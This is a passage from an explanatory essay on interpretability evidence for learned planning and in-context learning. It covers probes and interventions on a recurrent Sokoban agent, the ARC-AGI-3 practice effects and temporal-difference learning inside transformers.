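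Entrants in the competition can build systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation then tests on the fully private games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56 per cent. If that is right, a specialised system can do well on games its designers have never seen. The winning system may have changed its weights during the test, in which case its success would not be in-context learning.

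Such practice spoils the test for the Foundation, which wants to know how a model handles problems nobody prepared it for. It does less damage to the claim that a network has learned to learn, since RL² and DeepMind's Adaptive Agent were also trained on large numbers of related tasks. But it affects how broad a claim the score can support.

A model trained on a million imitation games could have learned that first levels introduce the main mechanic, that conspicuous objects usually matter, and that later levels combine earlier ideas. This would save it many actions in every private game, because those games all come from the same studio and use the same format. It would still have to discover each game's rules during play. If it did well, we could conclude that it can learn the rules of short, turn-based grid games, a family far wider than Dark Room but much narrower than games in general.

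Another set of games could help show how much practice contributes to the scores. Designers who had never seen ARC-AGI-3 could write games with a different display, different controls and no introductory level, and new human players could set the baseline. If Astra matched people on these games too, practice on ARC-style games would not explain its ARC-AGI-3 score well. If it needed five times as many actions as people, most of its efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 probably came from familiarity with such games.

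## Sokoban: evidence from inside the network when the task family is narrow

High scores on unfamiliar games don't show whether a network searches internally. Researchers have learned more about this by looking inside networks trained on a single puzzle game, Sokoban.

The player in Sokoban pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one move can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these experiments normally have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. A program generates the levels, and they all follow the same rules.

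Sokoban is a narrow test of held-out tasks. But simple rules, such as pushing each box to the nearest target, often fail because a box on one target can block the way to another. The agent therefore has to work out a solution, but since it sees the whole board, it has no hidden parameter to infer and doesn't need to learn from experience during the level. This makes Sokoban a good place to look for a learned optimizer, though not for a learned learning algorithm.

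### An agent with no built-in planner

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network called DRC on 900,000 Sokoban levels. They gave it neither the rules of the game nor a search procedure. The network's memory has the same layout as the board, with a list of numbers for each square. Each update computes a square's new numbers mainly from its own previous numbers and those of its neighbours, and partly from a rough summary of the whole board. The version researchers have studied most has three layers and makes three passes through them, called ticks, before every move.

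After a billion training steps, DRC solved 99 per cent of unseen levels. A large network without recurrence solved 96 per cent, and an agent with a built-in way of simulating future moves solved 84 per cent. DRC's performance fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven boxes, which was more than it had trained on.

Guez and colleagues then made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The board didn't change, so the agent gained no information, but its network kept computing. On a harder set of levels, this raised the success rate by about 5 per cent. A simpler recurrent network without the grid layout didn't improve.

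They deliberately defined planning by its effects, and the agent plans by that definition. The result is weaker evidence of search, because extra time could help even if the network never compared two plans. Detailed information moves only one square per update, so information about the far end of a winding corridor takes many updates to reach the agent's square.

### Reading planned moves from the network's state

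In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC agent and looked for plans in its memory. They guessed that a planning network would track, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each value can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct values depend on the rest of the episode, so researchers know them only after it ends.

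They tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict an answer from a network's internal numbers. Each probe had 160 weights and took as input only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square. Because the answer for most squares is "never", they scored the probes with macro F1, which gives all five answers equal weight and has a maximum of 1. In the second layer, the probes scored about 0.93 for box pushes and 0.86 for the agent's moves. Probes given only the square's original contents scored about 0.25 and 0.23.

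That baseline is weak, because little can be inferred about a route from the contents of one square. An untrained network would be a better control, as it was in the bandit experiments. Bush and colleagues did repeat their probes on copies of the agent saved throughout early training, and the scores rose as it trained. This suggests that the plans come mostly from training.

The method can also give a negative result. Probes trained to read the agent's next ten actions as a list, such as "left, left, up", had 64 times as many weights but did only slightly better than their baseline. The network seems to store its plan as directions attached to squares.

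A probe can be accurate even if the network doesn't use the information it decodes. For example, a probe could probably also read from the network's memory how many boxes are in the left half of the board, even if that number never affects a move.

### How the plan changes from tick to tick

When the agent stands still for five steps, its network gets 15 extra ticks of computation. Bush and colleagues applied their probes after each tick and found that the decoded plan predicted the agent's later actions with steadily increasing accuracy.

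In hand-made levels, Bush and colleagues could watch individual plans form. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once, until they met. Some plans changed as they formed. In one level, the network at first planned to push two boxes to the same target. One of those boxes could reach no other target, and over the fourth and fifth ticks the plan for the other box switched to a different target. These are selected examples, which the researchers describe as qualitative evidence.

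They also designed levels in which one box and target are next to each other at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the nearby box onto its target earns an immediate reward but permanently blocks the corridor. If the network has to work backward from the far end to detect the problem, a longer corridor should require more computation. With corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 idle steps to solve at least half of the levels. This result fits a search that spreads along the corridor, but a simpler process that spreads information at the same speed would produce the same pattern.

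Training also appears to have rewarded the agent for delaying until its plan was better. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although each step reduces its reward. When they forced it to stand still for six steps first, about three quarters of these early circles disappeared. On hard levels, the score of the decoded plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during circles and by 0.60 at comparable times outside them.

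### Changing the plan and watching the agent

An intervention tests whether the network uses the information that a probe finds. Each probe has a vector w for each answer, a list of 32 numbers that points towards that answer in the network's memory. Bush and colleagues added this vector to the memory g of a chosen square:

g′ = g + w.

If the memory is part of a plan, this should change the plan and then the agent's route. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. It normally chose the short route. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in per cent, with random vectors of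 similar size for comparison.

| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, though their results varied enormously between vectors. Almost any disturbance to the short route may therefore be enough to cause some of the agent's detours. The probe vectors still did much better in every layer. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the plans decoded afterwards had usually changed to match the new route.

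These results show that the stored directions affect behaviour, but not that the network chose them by comparing alternatives. Changing the directions would also change behaviour if the network had produced them some other way.

Another experiment with the corridor trap is harder to explain that way. The agent solved none of 200 such levels without extra time. Bush and colleagues added a vector at the corridor entrance representing that the agent would step there later, and did not edit the memory of the nearby box's square. This worked very well in the second layer, where the edit led the agent to push the box out of the way and solve the level. Editing the box's own square in that layer worked no better than adding random vectors. Changing the agent's planned path therefore changed what the network did with a box elsewhere, as one would expect if it checks its plans against each other.

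Taufeeque and colleagues ran stricter tests in 2024, on ordinary hard levels instead of hand-made ones. Their probe predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. When they edited the planned direction of a box, the box moved as intended 49 per cent of the time. The rate was 82 per cent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted success with any of them, which allows for directions that would obviously ruin the level. Editing the agent's own planned direction worked 7 per cent of the time, or 21 per cent on the more generous count. The near-perfect rates for the agent's route in the hand-made levels therefore don't hold in ordinary play.

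### The circuit that builds paths

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan without probes in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. In the 59 channels they call path channels, a high number on a square means a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction, or in one of several directions.

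To check these labels, they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. It fell by 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3 per cent when they did it to 37 path channels chosen at random. Editing the channels directly changed the agent's own movements more reliably than editing through probes had, raising the success rate from 21 to 53 per cent. That is still below the 86 per cent for boxes because the channels for the agent's own movements matter only when it isn't pushing a box.

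The weights between the channels show how a plan grows. Suppose a row has five squares, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 5. The agent has to push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. In simplified form, the network does this in three stages:

1. Weights that respond to the picture of the board activate the "push right" channel on square 1, where the box is, and on square 4, next to the target.
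2. Other weights copy the activation one square forward from the box and one square backward from the target, which adds squares 2 and 3.
3. The two halves have met, so the path is complete. Negative signals at the box and the target stop it from growing further.

Extending the path from the box alone would have taken three steps instead of one. The weights that continue a path in a straight line are stronger than those that turn it, so paths tend to turn only when they can't go straight.

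A wall on square 3 produces a negative activation that the same weights carry back along the path. This removes the last few squares from the path and lets another route replace them. When two paths conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues worked this out in detail for one trained network and found the same kinds of channels and path-extending weights in four others.

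### Is it a learned optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires both internal search and an explicitly represented objective. The two papers by Taufeeque's group differ somewhat in what they suggest about whether the Sokoban network meets this definition.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with "low confidence" that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and pick the best. They looked for a representation of each plan's value and found none. The extra time a level needed was also unrelated to how many positions a standard search program had to examine. Finally, performance stopped improving with extra time and fell slightly after 16 idle steps, whereas a thorough search would normally keep improving.

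The circuit they described in 2025 looks more like search. It builds partial paths and drops those that hit obstacles, and the rest compete. The strength of an activation may serve as a rough score, although nobody has shown that it measures how good a plan is. The network's tendency to take short routes might not depend on a score, since the two halves of a short route meet sooner.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists separate claims about planning in agents like these, including that a probe can recover consequences several moves ahead and that the agent revises a plan when its route is blocked or inferior. The evidence that DRC represents moves far ahead is very strong. There is good evidence that it drops blocked routes, but less evidence that it weighs one workable route against another.

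The objective is the weakest part of the case. Some channels mark where the targets are, and paths extend backward from them, so the network clearly represents where the boxes need to go. But the preference for connecting boxes to targets seems to be built into the weights that extend the paths. If so, there may be no separate objective for researchers to inspect. The network is a learned optimizer on a loose reading of the definition, but a strict reading requires an explicit objective, and so far researchers have found only a form of search. Either way, the Sokoban network is a much better candidate than a network that follows the rule Marks proposed for Dark Room.

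Researchers got this far without giving the agent a single new kind of task, because their tests didn't depend on its scores alone.

### Larger boards and unfamiliar levels

The original agent can't play on larger boards because its final stage only accepts a fixed number of squares. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that stage with probes that read the next action from the memory, and tested the modified agent on published collections of levels. It solved 221 of 486 levels that fitted the original size (45 per cent), 38 of 203 that were larger in one dimension (19 per cent) and 64 of 484 that were larger in both (13 per cent). Some larger levels had three or four times the area and number of boxes seen in training.

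The planning mechanism therefore works outside the training support, but not reliably. Larger levels also tend to be harder, so the falling scores don't show how much of the decline is due to size itself. A test with long zigzag corridors is more informative because these levels are easy apart from their length. The agent solved them on boards up to 15 by 15 and failed on every larger one, however long it had to compute.

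The later paper suggests a reason. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which helped the network hold longer paths in memory, and the agent then solved a level on a 40 by 40 board. This is only one level, but it's a good sign that they understood the mechanism well enough to improve it.

Bush and colleagues also tried stranger changes to the board. With the agent removed, the network still formed routes from boxes to targets, though it sometimes lost them later. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the network found another in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it switched to it in only three of five examples.

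This does not make the planner general, because its weights encode how boxes move in Sokoban. An agent that plans well there could be useless at any other game. The network's layout also suits the puzzle unusually well, because each part of the memory corresponds to a square. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a network without recurrence, and preliminary signs in a DRC agent trained on a simplified Pac-Man. Both networks also process their input as a grid, and whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment "remains unanswered".

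### Temporal-difference learning inside a transformer

The Sokoban agent improves its plan by computing for longer. A network that reinforcement-learns in context has to improve by using experience, so researchers need to look for something different inside it. One candidate is temporal-difference (TD) learning, a standard method for estimating how much reward will follow from each state. After moving from state s to state s′ and receiving reward r, it changes the estimate v(s) to

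v(s) + α [r + γ v(s′) − v(s)],

where α sets the size of the change and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose v(s) is 2, the reward is 1, v(s′) is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The new evidence suggests a value of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, from 2 to 2.35.

*Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a transformer can make such updates internally, using the experience in its context window. The paper supports this partly with mathematics, showing how to choose weights that implement TD and giving two distinct ways to do so with a single layer. This alone would prove only that a transformer can implement TD, not that training would produce one that does.

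The paper also reports that TD emerged in trained transformers. The transformers were trained on a series of new tasks, each with its own rewards and transition probabilities. For a one-layer network, the researchers could track individual weights during training. They also compared the network's value estimates with TD's, and compared how sensitive both were to changes in the input. They reached the same conclusion with standard attention, and with separate weights for each layer.

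This is better evidence of a specific learning algorithm than a rising score in Dark Room, because it concerns the calculation the network performs. But the tasks contain no actions, so the network only estimates the value of states in experience it is given and never has to explore. The training procedure was also a form of TD, which may have made this solution easier to find. The result therefore can't establish that networks trained by Algorithm Distillation, which do choose actions, also contain TD.

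For deeper transformers, matching estimates are weaker evidence than inspecting weights, as with the regression networks. An intervention like those in Sokoban could help. If researchers raised the network's internal estimate for s′ by 1 partway through its layers, one TD update with the values above should raise the estimate for s by an extra 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. There would be no particular reason to expect that increase from a network that reached its estimates another way.
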